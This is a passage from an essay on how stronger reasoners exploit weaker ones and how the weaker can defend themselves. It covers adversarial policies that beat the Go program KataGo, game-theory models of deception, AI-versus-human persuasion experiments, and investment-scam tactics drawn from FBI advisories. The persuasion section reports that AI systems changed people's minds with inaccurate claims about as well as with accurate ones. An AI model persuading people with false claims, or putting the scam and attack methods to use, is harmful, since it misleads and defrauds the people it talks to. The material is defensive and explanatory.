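The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary passed as well and won on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. The strongest version of this second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train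 KataGo.

Both adversarial programs that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so a single scale of ability cannot explain the results.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues took the passing adversary, which had trained only against KataGo without search, and played it against a version of KataGo that used 8 visits per move. The adversary won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. It was no better at Go in general, so the gain came from predicting this opponent's moves more accurately.

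The ring attack also won some games against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer. An attacker can therefore exploit a weakness that many players share, even against a victim he has never practised on. A scammer has no copy of his target to practise on, but he may have tried the same story on thousands of people who reason in much the same way.

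### Closing one hole at a time

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences, including this one, by training new adversaries against them.

| Defence | Against attacks already known | Against newly trained adversaries |
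|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | Defended well | The December 2023 version lost 91% of games to one adversary at 512 visits; the May 2024 version lost 56% to another at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% to one adversary at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096; lost 42% to another at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

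Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences and find all the variations about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over to the next.

One new attack, quite different from the others, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* explains that this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and that KataGo's network appears to ignore it. Ignoring the rule is a sensible shortcut in ordinary play, but it fails against an opponent who steers the game towards the rare exceptions, so in this respect KataGo's network is a naive reasoner.

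The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding it. In the nine-round procedure, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The attackers have an advantage because the victim doesn't adapt while they search. Gleave remarked that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably. A player who remembered the games would lose a few and then adapt. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update themselves while an attacker is still learning.

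Later research has reported similar weaknesses in other games:

- *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) attacks a program for Overcooked, a cooking game in which the players work together. The program scores 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner that the method trained to expose its weaknesses.
- *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that looks for situations in which a program makes mistakes, without training an opponent at all.
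- *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a card game that are closely matched head to head. Against a learner trained to exploit them, their results were 28 points apart. This rests on one training run per agent, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

KataGo's website announced a new, very strong network in April 2026. The Go attacks described here targeted networks from May 2024 or earlier, so their win rates may not apply to the new one.

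Ordinary skill is still much less effective against KataGo than the adversaries' methods. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him beforehand as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game." The adversaries, which Shin would easily beat, won even games against earlier versions of KataGo.

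### When deception is worth its cost

If predicting others is such an advantage, one might expect a population to fill up with deceivers. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how deception and preferences evolve together.

In this model, individuals from a very large population meet in random pairs and play a game. Each has preferences, which may differ from its material payoff, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels reduce that payoff more. When two individuals of different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and respond to them as well as they can. Types with higher payoffs become more common.

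In almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays *efficiently*, which means that each pair earns as much as possible in total. But efficient play is not always stable. For games in which players can punish a cheat, Heller and Mohlin prove that it is stable only if the gain from cheating on it is smaller than the *effective cost of deception*:

effective cost = cost of a higher level / chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level

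If there are several higher levels, the one with the smallest ratio counts.

Suppose two partners earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 4 and the other earns nothing, so cheating a cooperator earns 1 more than cooperating. Suppose also that reasoning at a higher level lowers a player's earnings by 0.3 per meeting. If it lets the player deceive a cooperator half the time, the average gain is 0.5 per meeting, which is more than 0.3, so deceivers can invade a population of cooperators. If deception works only a fifth of the time, the average gain falls to 0.2, and cooperation survives.

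The formula suggests that a defence can be useful without being reliable. Halving a deceiver's chance of success doubles the average effort needed for each success, even though some victims still fall for the trick.

This conclusion depends on some generous assumptions. In the basic model, a failed deception completely reveals the deceiver's preferences, whereas a failed scammer can often walk away without anyone learning what he wanted. Heller and Mohlin also simplify by using one number for both the ability to deceive and the ability to avoid being deceived. Such abilities can differ widely, as with the Go adversaries, which fool KataGo but lose to amateurs.

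In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no efficient outcome to aim for. Heller and Mohlin find a stable population there in which several levels coexist, and higher levels win more but pay for it. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the higher level always wins, and each step up from the lowest level costs 2/3. Three equally common levels then earn the same:

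| Level | Average result of play | Cost of the level | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Middle | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Highest | 2/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 |

If everyone had stayed at the lowest level, the average result would have been zero. Those at the highest level exploit everyone below them, but the ability to do so uses up their advantage, leaving them no better off than their victims.

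## When to stop weighing arguments you cannot assess

A buyer who suspects that a seller reasons better than she does will probably still inspect his offer. If she finds nothing wrong, how reassured she should be depends on how likely she was to find a trick if there was one.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose half the offers a person receives are scams, and she never mistakes an honest offer for a scam. If the scammers are as skilled as she is and she catches 90% of their scams, then out of 100 offers, 5 scams and 50 honest offers pass her inspection. An offer that passes has a 5/55 chance of being a scam, or 9%. If the scammers are much more skilled and she catches only 10% of their scams, 45 scams pass, and the chance is 45/95, or 47%. That is close to the 50% chance before she inspected the offer, so she has learned almost nothing despite looking just as hard.

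She often won't know which kind of scammer she faces. If half are her equals and half are much better, 25 of the 50 scams pass, and an offer that passes has a one in three chance of being a scam. The better scammers made half of the 50 scams but nine in ten of those that pass. She is also likely to overestimate her skill, because she remembers the tricks she caught and never learned about some of the ones she missed.

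Looking again may not help a buyer much, because she will probably check the same places each time, while the seller can use a trick she hasn't imagined. Ten looks would find about 65% of tricks if each had an independent 10% chance of success, but looking in the same places will probably find fewer. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, similarly says that attackers can search for states of a system that its designer never thought of. It also says that a system with no flaws is safe however clever the attacker is. In the same way, a cleverer seller has little advantage if his offer is so simple that the buyer can check every part of it, but a forty-page pension contract gives him many places to hide something.

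When she can't check everything, she may learn more from the seller's incentives than from the contract. Suppose 80% of fraudulent pension offers, but only 40% of honest ones, come from advisers who earn a commission if the client signs. Learning that her adviser earns one raises the chance of a scam from 50% to 67%, and learning that he doesn't lowers it to 25%. Looking for a trick by someone who reasons much better than she does, and finding none, lowered it only to 47%. She needs to learn about the commission from someone other than the adviser, though.

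### Epistemic learned helplessness

Someone whose judgement of an argument is very unreliable may do better to ignore the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failures, and Alexander applies the term to evaluating arguments.

As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposes a radically different ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, as he did the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped by reading other unorthodox authors. They traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike, and each seemed to have overwhelming evidence.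 His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. In some fields, false theories sound as convincing to him as true ones.
2. The fact that an argument convinces him is therefore equally likely whether its conclusion is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
3. Learning enough to tell the difference would take too long. For ancient history, he imagines thirty years.
4. He should therefore ignore such arguments and keep his prior, which in this case he takes from professors of archaeology.

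The first step is an empirical claim that readers can test on themselves. Someone who finds five mutually incompatible theories convincing knows that at least four false theories have convinced her.

Alexander's conclusion is slightly too strong. He says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. But an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 1% prior at 1%, and a 1% chance of a gas leak is worth a phone call even if the caller cannot follow the argument for it. The ratio may also be a little above 1, as with the clever arguer's case for the box. If true theories convinced a listener 90% of the time and false ones 60%, a 1% prior would rise to about 1.5%. For an improbable claim, the listener loses little accuracy by ignoring the argument.

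Alexander himself ignores only notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. But he thinks acting on whatever argument seems valid is a mistake for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He offers no data for these figures, but he points to doctors, who often ignore exciting new studies because many turn out to be wrong, and wait for repeated studies and reviews instead.

### What the policy gets wrong

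Keeping one's prior protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander accepts this, and notes that the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird to people raised in some circles. He also thinks that people who never learned to do this are more likely to adopt bad ideas, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

Deferring to respected people has the same weakness. A law student commenting on the essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved, up to the US Supreme Court, had convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. A person could claim to follow Alexander's advice either by refusing to be argued into anything strange, which might have led them to reject sterilisation, or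 by trusting the most prestigious authorities, which would probably have led them to accept it.

The policy also makes it harder to learn from experts. A beginner can't tell an expert's argument for a surprising truth from a crackpot's argument, so she ignores both. She can still accept the expert's conclusion on trust, but she won't learn enough to judge the next argument herself. She also has to decide who the experts are, which may be as hard for her as judging their arguments.

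### Hostile epistemology

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that nobody can decide with complete safety when to stop weighing arguments they cannot assess. Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* (2023) defines its title as the study of how features of an environment exploit weaknesses in people's thinking. An opponent may be responsible, but nobody has to intend the harm. For example, a food company that keeps whichever recipes sell best may end up exploiting people's weakness for sugar.

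Philosophers such as Quassim Cassam explain belief in conspiracy theories partly by vices like gullibility. Nguyen replies that careful people are vulnerable too, because nobody has time to investigate everything. Everyone needs a *thought-terminating heuristic*, a rough signal for when to stop. He suggests that many people use a feeling of clarity, the sense that all the pieces fit together. Someone who doesn't care about the truth can design a story to produce this feeling, much as a fast-food company that doesn't care about nutrition can concentrate on taste. If the buyer in the pension example stops reading once the contract seems to make sense, a clear summary on the first page may keep her from reaching the trick.

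Having to trust experts creates a second weakness. Nguyen's wife is a chemist who relies on statistical software that she isn't qualified to check. People in her position have to judge experts by signs such as a university post or a lab coat, which others can fake. Checking whether an institution has approved the expert only raises the question of which institutions to trust. Experts can't solve the problem by explaining themselves, because non-experts often can't follow their real reasons.

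Someone may therefore trust a fake institution that tells her to distrust all the others. When outsiders offer her good arguments against it, she can ignore them for the reasons Alexander gives. How well his policy works for her depends on how reliable her trusted sources were when she adopted it.

Switching to a new signal helps only until manipulators adapt to it. Nguyen assumes that the better a bottle's label looks, the worse the drink, because many new alcohol companies spend their effort on marketing. This made him miss an excellent local whiskey whose maker had an artist in the family. If enough buyers adopted his rule, marketers would switch to plain labels. He also recommends being suspicious of ideas that are too "delicious", meaning easy to accept, pleasant and in line with what one wants to believe, but he expects manipulators to adapt to that too.

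Nguyen calls his account "hand-wavey", and much of his evidence that people stop inquiring once something seems clear is indirect. He argues only that exploitation is another possible explanation for false beliefs, so his paper doesn't show how often it is the right one. He still holds people responsible for changing their rules when they see signs of error, though a manipulator may be able to hide those signs.

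### Three responses to capable opponents

Someone who expects clever opponents to exploit any rule she uses may change her behaviour more drastically. In *Paranoia*, Habryka (2025) describes three ways she might do so. He starts with the market for lemons, where a buyer could protect herself by paying for an inspection, but the seller may control the inspectors too. Habryka thinks nobody has a general solution to this problem, and that people's responses to it often look insane from the outside but can be reasonable.

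The first response is to shut out the source. American courts keep much relevant evidence from juries, partly for fear that lawyers would use it to mislead them. Habryka began ignoring the CDC, the US public health agency, early in the Covid pandemic because he believed it was misrepresenting the evidence on masks and he couldn't tell which of its scientists to trust. But this response also shuts out honest information. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded that American forces faced about 600,000 opponents. By his account, his superiors insisted on official numbers and settled on 299,000.

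The second is to expel anyone suspected of deception. In 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants, and the campaign against communists that followed harmed many innocent people. It also caught real spies, but their guilt was hard to prove in public. The United States government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 amid worldwide protests. It waited until 1995 to release decrypted messages showing that Julius had been part of a Soviet spy ring. Habryka warns that a purge may leave only the most competent schemers. If an organisation has ten clumsy spies and ten skilled ones, and investigators catch 90% of the clumsy spies and 10% of the skilled ones, one clumsy spy and nine skilled ones will remain.

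The third is to become unpredictable and vindictive. Habryka's example is President Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. Unpredictability can protect a player, as coin flips did against the slot machines, but the player gives up the benefits of choosing the best option and of being predictable to friends. Acting on impulse may also fail, because an opponent who knows a player well may be able to predict her impulses.

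All three are harmful if there was no opponent. Even without drastic measures, too much caution can make people wrongly believe that others mean them harm, as *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) points out. Habryka concludes that people should avoid behavior that forces others to be paranoid.

A commenter called Unnamed challenged much of this account. He argued that Covid misinformation and spies are not cases of adverse selection, and that Nixon was making a threat, not coping with deception. He also doubted that there are exactly three responses. He thought paranoia usually means distrusting one source while too readily believing others, such as a group that shares the distrust. If he is right, a paranoid person may be easier to deceive than a trusting one, because an opponent only has to join her in attacking the source she distrusts.

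Habryka accepted that the Nixon example was weak and that spies don't fit the lemons model well, but defended his view of the pandemic. He said people in such environments usually combine all three responses, as he had done in dysfunctional workplaces. To explain why there might be only three, he imagined a larger agent that simulates a smaller one and controls some of what it observes. The smaller agent can stop relying on those observations, reveal less about how it works, or make itself harder to predict. But hiding how one works is different from expelling suspects, so this model does not quite produce his original list. Habryka called the criticism reasonable in a follow-up post, *Diagonalization*. People can also respond in other ways, such as relying on friends' recommendations or following a procedure fixed in advance.

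Another commenter objected that Bayesian models cannot account for an opponent who does something the reasoner never considered. The reply was that these models handle the market for lemons well. Both are right, because buyers in that market know sellers may be hiding defects, even if they cannot see them. Someone who doesn't know what kind of trick to expect can still assign some probability to an unknown trick, as with the mail-order prophet, but this won't tell her where to look.

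### How far persuasion depends on truth

The case for ignoring arguments rests on the claim that false ones can be as convincing as true ones. Alexander's evidence was his own reading, but experiments now provide a better test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

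In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

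| Persuaders | Selection or preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Recruited from an online survey platform | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and spent about 8 paid hours researching them | 8.3 |
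| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Spent about 8 more hours practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructed to persuade by providing information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. The top prize was £1,000 in every human group except the 132 laypeople, whose best performers earned a £10 bonus. The improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

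The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

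Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up. These correlations do not prove that adding a false claim would make a conversation more persuasive, but they support Alexander's first step, at least for people discussing policy with a stranger.

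Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. But there may be some tension between persuasiveness and accuracy. In an earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by DIGIT, AI systems told to emphasise facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic instruction to persuade, but also less accurate. The institute cautioned that this did not mean false claims persuade better. A system asked for a great deal of information may run out of reliable material.

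In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

None of these experiments tested scams. The charity was real, and nobody could lose more than £1. The policy positions were matters of opinion, so the experiments could not show how easily a persuader can talk someone out of a belief that is plainly true. They also did not test defences such as asking a friend for advice. The participants had volunteered for online studies and talked to strangers by text. Other people might respond differently, and so might anyone talking face to face or to someone they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that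 experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the humans they tested.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fading would not help someone who pays a scammer before the conversation ends, but it suggests that waiting before paying could protect her. The follow-up came too late to show whether a day or a week would be enough.

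## Evidence of honesty that is hard to fake

Waiting before paying helps a buyer most if she uses the time to gather evidence, but a scammer may have planted some of what she finds. Evidence favours honesty only to the extent that an honest party is more likely to produce it than a dishonest one. Suppose 95% of honest online shops have a professional-looking website, but so do 90% of fake ones. The website favours honesty by only about 1.06 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of honest shops and 2% of fake ones have filed ten years of accounts with the official company register. The accounts favour honesty by 30 to 1. A buyer who starts 80% confident that a shop is honest should be 81% confident after seeing its website and 99% confident after finding its accounts.

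Ten years of company accounts are stronger evidence of honesty than a website, even though fewer honest shops have them. A fraudster can put up a website in an afternoon, but to have the accounts he must plan ten years ahead or buy an old company.

### A good record in small deals

Past behaviour, perhaps the most natural evidence of honesty, can be faked while the stakes are small. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she does not know and can judge only by his actions. He may be a friend who shares her interests or an enemy with opposing interests. As Morris (2001) summarises the result in *Political Correctness*, the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. He tells the truth while the stakes are small, because a lie would gain him little and lose him her trust.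 Once enough is at stake, he lies, and she stops believing him.

Suppose 10% of a buyer's possible partners are enemies, and all partners, including the enemies, behave well in small deals. After ten good deals with one partner, the chance that he is an enemy is still 10%. If each enemy instead had a one in five chance of cheating in every small deal, only 11% of them would get through ten deals without cheating, and ten good deals would lower the chance that a partner is an enemy to about 1%.

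An enemy can also build false confidence by doing nothing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who leaves secret information unused for a while to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

Whether an enemy waits to cheat depends partly on how fast the deals grow. Suppose cheating earns him the full value of the current deal but ends the relationship. An honest deal earns him 10% of its value and leaves an 80% chance of another.

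- If the deals double each time, cheating in a £100 deal earns him £100. Behaving well earns £10 now and an 80% chance to cheat in a £200 deal, worth £170 in all. He waits, and keeps waiting while the deals keep doubling.
- If every deal is worth £100, waiting is worth only £10 + £80 = £90, so he cheats at once.

With these numbers, the enemy waits if the deals grow by more than 12.5% each time. A buyer who raises the stakes slowly therefore learns more from each good deal than one who raises them quickly, as long as the enemy doesn't expect a much bigger deal later.

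Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, work out how the stakes should grow in a model with a similar problem. In one example, a manufacturer knows the demand for a product and advises a retailer, who sets the price and may have different aims. If the possible conflict is large and the retailer's reputation is poor, the stakes should start small and rise. In a three-deal case, a biased retailer's preferred price differs from the manufacturer's by as much as the right price for high demand differs from the right price for low demand. The deals should carry about 5%, 19% and 76% of the total stakes.

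In the first two deals, a biased retailer does equally well by cheating or by waiting, so some cheat and reveal themselves. The manufacturer can become more confident in the others, but any remaining biased retailer will cheat in the last and largest deal. If the possible conflict is small, the manufacturer does better by starting with large stakes.

Experiments also provide some support for starting small. Atakan and colleagues report that James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson found evidence for it in a two-round game, and that people in a later experiment chose to start small when they could set the stakes themselves.

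### Scams that pay out first

Some investment scams follow Sobel's pattern closely. *Investment Fraud*, a guide from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how scammers direct a victim to a fake trading platform that shows excellent returns. Early on, they commonly let her withdraw her deposit and earnings, which reassures her that the platform is real. When she later tries to withdraw everything, she finds her account frozen, and the scammers demand "taxes" or "fees" to unlock it. Victims often pay more at this point than they had deposited.

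Suppose a scammer pays £550 to everyone who deposits £500, so he loses £50 on each withdrawal. If one in 20 of these people then invests £20,000, he spends £1,000 to get it. An investor who has withdrawn her £550 can rule out a scammer who never pays anyone, but not one who pays out small sums, because an honest platform would have paid her too. A withdrawal after the large deposit would distinguish the two, but by then her money is at risk.

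WKBW's *Crypto balances skyrocketed but cashing out was impossible* reports on two victims, Karen and Michael, whose small initial investments appeared to multiply almost immediately. Starting small limits what someone can lose in the first deal, but it does not justify a much larger second one.

### Advisers who are sometimes wrong

In the simplest case, an honest adviser is always right, so one false statement exposes an enemy. But real advisers make honest mistakes, so a dishonest one can pass off a lie as a mistake. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to cover this and show that someone with inside information can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

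Suppose an honest adviser's tips are right 70% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses one tip in five, so his tips are right 62% of the time. If an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser is dishonest, one wrong tip should raise that estimate only to about 12%.

Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an adviser's private information is right 80% of the time. An honest adviser reports that information, while a biased one always recommends buying. If an investor is 90% sure that her adviser is honest, a recommendation to buy should raise her estimate of the chance that the share will rise to 75%. If she is only 50% sure, it should raise her estimate to 60%. Advice not to buy should lower it to 20% in either case, because only an honest adviser would give it. This example assumes that honest advisers report what they know, but Morris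 points out that they may distort their advice too.

Warning an investor against a share is an attractive way for an adviser to prove his honesty. An honest adviser who wants the investor to listen to him next year may therefore warn her against a share that he thinks will rise. A biased adviser has the same reason to give an occasional warning. Morris proves that if an honest adviser cares enough about his future influence, his current advice conveys no information.

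People seem to give up short-term gains to protect their credibility. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (*Fool Me Once*, 2020), leaders with private information could advise others to invest in a joint venture. The leaders sometimes chose not to recommend an investment that might have been profitable for them. So a salesman who talks a customer out of one purchase may be honest, or he may expect to earn more from her next one.

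### Costly signals and deposits

A seller who says he is honest gives the buyer no useful evidence, because a cheat can say it just as easily. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls a situation a *babbling equilibrium* when the sender's messages do not depend on his type and the receiver's response does not depend on the message. Words can become informative if lying is expensive, for instance because a court may fine the liar. But *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that some exaggeration may remain. In its main results, low types of sender reveal their type, while groups of higher types remain hard to tell apart.

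A *costly signal* is an act that an honest party can afford and a dishonest one cannot profitably imitate. It has to meet two conditions:

- For an honest party, the signal costs less than he gains by winning the buyer's trust.
- For a cheat, it costs more than he gains by winning her trust.

A deposit can meet both. Suppose a roofer asks for £3,000 before starting work. An honest roofer would make £600 profit on the job, while a cheat would keep the £3,000 and disappear. The customer asks him to leave £4,000 with an escrow agent, a neutral third party who returns it to him if he does the work and gives it to the customer if he doesn't. The agent rules against 80% of cheats and, by mistake, against 2% of honest roofers.

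| Roofer | Gain from the job | Average loss from the deposit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | £600 | £80 | £520 |
| Cheat | £3,000 | £3,200 | −£200 |

Any deposit between £3,750 and £30,000 would deter the cheat and still leave the honest roofer with a profit. This range depends heavily on how often the agent rules against cheats. If he ruled against only one in ten, the deposit would have to exceed £30,000 to deter cheating, and the honest roofer would then lose money too.

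Expense alone doesn't show that a firm is honest, because a fraudster can spread the cost over many victims. A fraudster who pays £20,000 for an impressive office and robs 200 people there has spent only £100 on each. An honest firm with fewer customers might find the same office harder to afford.

A scammer can also fake a deposit. IC3 describes "matching", in which scammers add their own money to a victim's portfolio to help her reach an investment goal. They risk nothing, because they control the platform that receives the money, but the deposit can look like a sign of commitment. Other scammers ask the victim to pay a deposit to show that she is serious. Paying it gives her no evidence that they are honest, though it may show them that she is.

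A continuing relationship can serve as a bond without any deposit. Halac (2012) explains that in an informal agreement that no court will enforce, the value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise to pay. If a supplier earns £200 a month from a customer and expects to keep her for another year, he would lose about £2,400 by cheating her. That is some reason to trust him with £1,000, but not with £10,000. She may also overestimate how much he values her business, for instance if he plans to retire next month.

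Another way to limit the gain from cheating is to divide a deal into stages. The course outline *Credibility* lists moving in small steps as one way to make a commitment believable, and gives contracts with house contractors as an example. If a customer pays for a £12,000 kitchen in twelve equal stages, each after that part of the work is finished, the contractor never holds money for work he has not done. He risks at most £1,000 if the customer refuses to pay.

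### Checking independently

When a buyer can't get a deposit, she may be able to ask someone else about the seller, but she should find that person herself. Suppose a caller says he is from her bank and gives her a number to ring for confirmation. Whoever answers will confirm his story whether he is honest or a fraud, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she instead rings the number printed on her bank card, a fraud can't easily arrange for the person who answers to support him.

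The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) advises people not to call numbers in pop-ups, texts or emails without verifying them first, and to check strangers' identities through third parties. It describes scammers who send couriers to collect cash from their victims. The scammers give the victim a password or the serial number of a dollar bill, and the courier then gives her the password or shows her the bill. This is good evidence that he works for the people she has been talking to, but not that they are honest.

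Scammers sometimes disguise a scam as a fraud check. IC3's *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments* describes a text message that appears to come from the victim's bank and asks whether she tried to make a $5,000 payment. The scammers then persuade her to "reverse" this fictitious payment by sending money to accounts they control.

Checking takes time, so a scammer has a strong reason to hurry the target. IC3 mentions false claims that an opportunity is available only briefly. Suppose 60% of scams but 10% of honest offers require an answer the same day. That requirement would then multiply the odds of a scam by six, raising a 5% chance to 24%.

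The buyer can learn more by asking for another day. An honest seller usually loses little by agreeing, while a scammer may lose the sale if the buyer uses the day to check the offer. Some honest sellers do have deadlines, such as the closing time of an auction, but she can often confirm these independently. IC3 also recommends taking a moment to check online content that arouses anger, fear or disbelief against reputable news sources or known official channels.

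### The dealer who owns the inspector

Supposedly independent checks fail if the seller controls the person who makes them. In Habryka's version of the market for lemons, the dealer runs both the inspection business and a new business that certifies its inspectors.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *FBI warns scammers are posing as agents to victimize fraud victims again* (2026), after a victim tells scammers that she is going to report them to the FBI, someone posing as an FBI agent may contact her and send a link for updating her complaint. The link may install malicious software or lead to a site that collects her financial details. In another version, an AI-generated video of a senior FBI official directs victims to a fake IC3 website.

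More checks do not help much if the same person may control them all. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are bad. Honest inspectors pass every good car and one in ten bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. There is a 20% chance that the dealer controls all the inspectors he recommends, in which case they pass every car.

| Clean reports | Chance the car is bad, using the dealer's inspectors | Chance the car is bad, using inspectors the buyer found separately |
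|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

In the last column, each inspector has a separate 20% chance of being paid by the dealer. In the middle column, even a hundred clean reports would leave the chance at about 17%, because they would all be worthless if the dealer controlled the inspectors. Having the inspectors certified would not help if he might control the certifier too.

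The buyer can't eliminate this risk, but she can make corruption more expensive by picking a garage at random. If the dealer has bribed five of the town's fifty garages, she has only a 10% chance of picking one of them. To raise that chance to 90%, he would have to bribe forty more. WKBW reports that the FBI advises potential investors to talk to someone they trust, look for complaints, and check that the business has the proper licence or registration. A scammer would find it hard to corrupt all these sources, especially a friend he doesn't know about.

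### How a weak checker can test a stronger party

Random choices can protect a buyer even against someone who reasons far better than she does. A common illustration involves a colour-blind woman with two balls that look identical to her. A man tells her that one is red and the other green. To test him, she repeats three steps:

1. She shows him the balls, one in each hand, then puts them behind her back.
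2. She either swaps them or leaves them as they were, according to a coin toss that he can't see.
3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the balls are different colours, he can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all 20. After 20 correct answers, she should think it about 10,000 times more likely that he is telling the truth than that he is bluffing, even if she was 99% sure at the start that he was bluffing.

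This test is harder to cheat than a demonstration that can be rigged, where fraud succeeds as reliably as the real thing. To bluff his way through, the man would have to predict her coin tosses, and intelligence does not help with that. She must keep the tosses secret and use a real coin, because he might notice a pattern in swaps that she chose herself. Passing shows only that he can tell the balls apart, which he could do if both were red but one had a scratch that she had missed.

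Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who has only a limited amount. It must meet two conditions:

- If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with a probability close to 1.
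- If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a tiny probability, whatever strategy he uses.

The verifier only needs to trust that her own coin tosses are random, and she doesn't need to trust the prover or know how he works.

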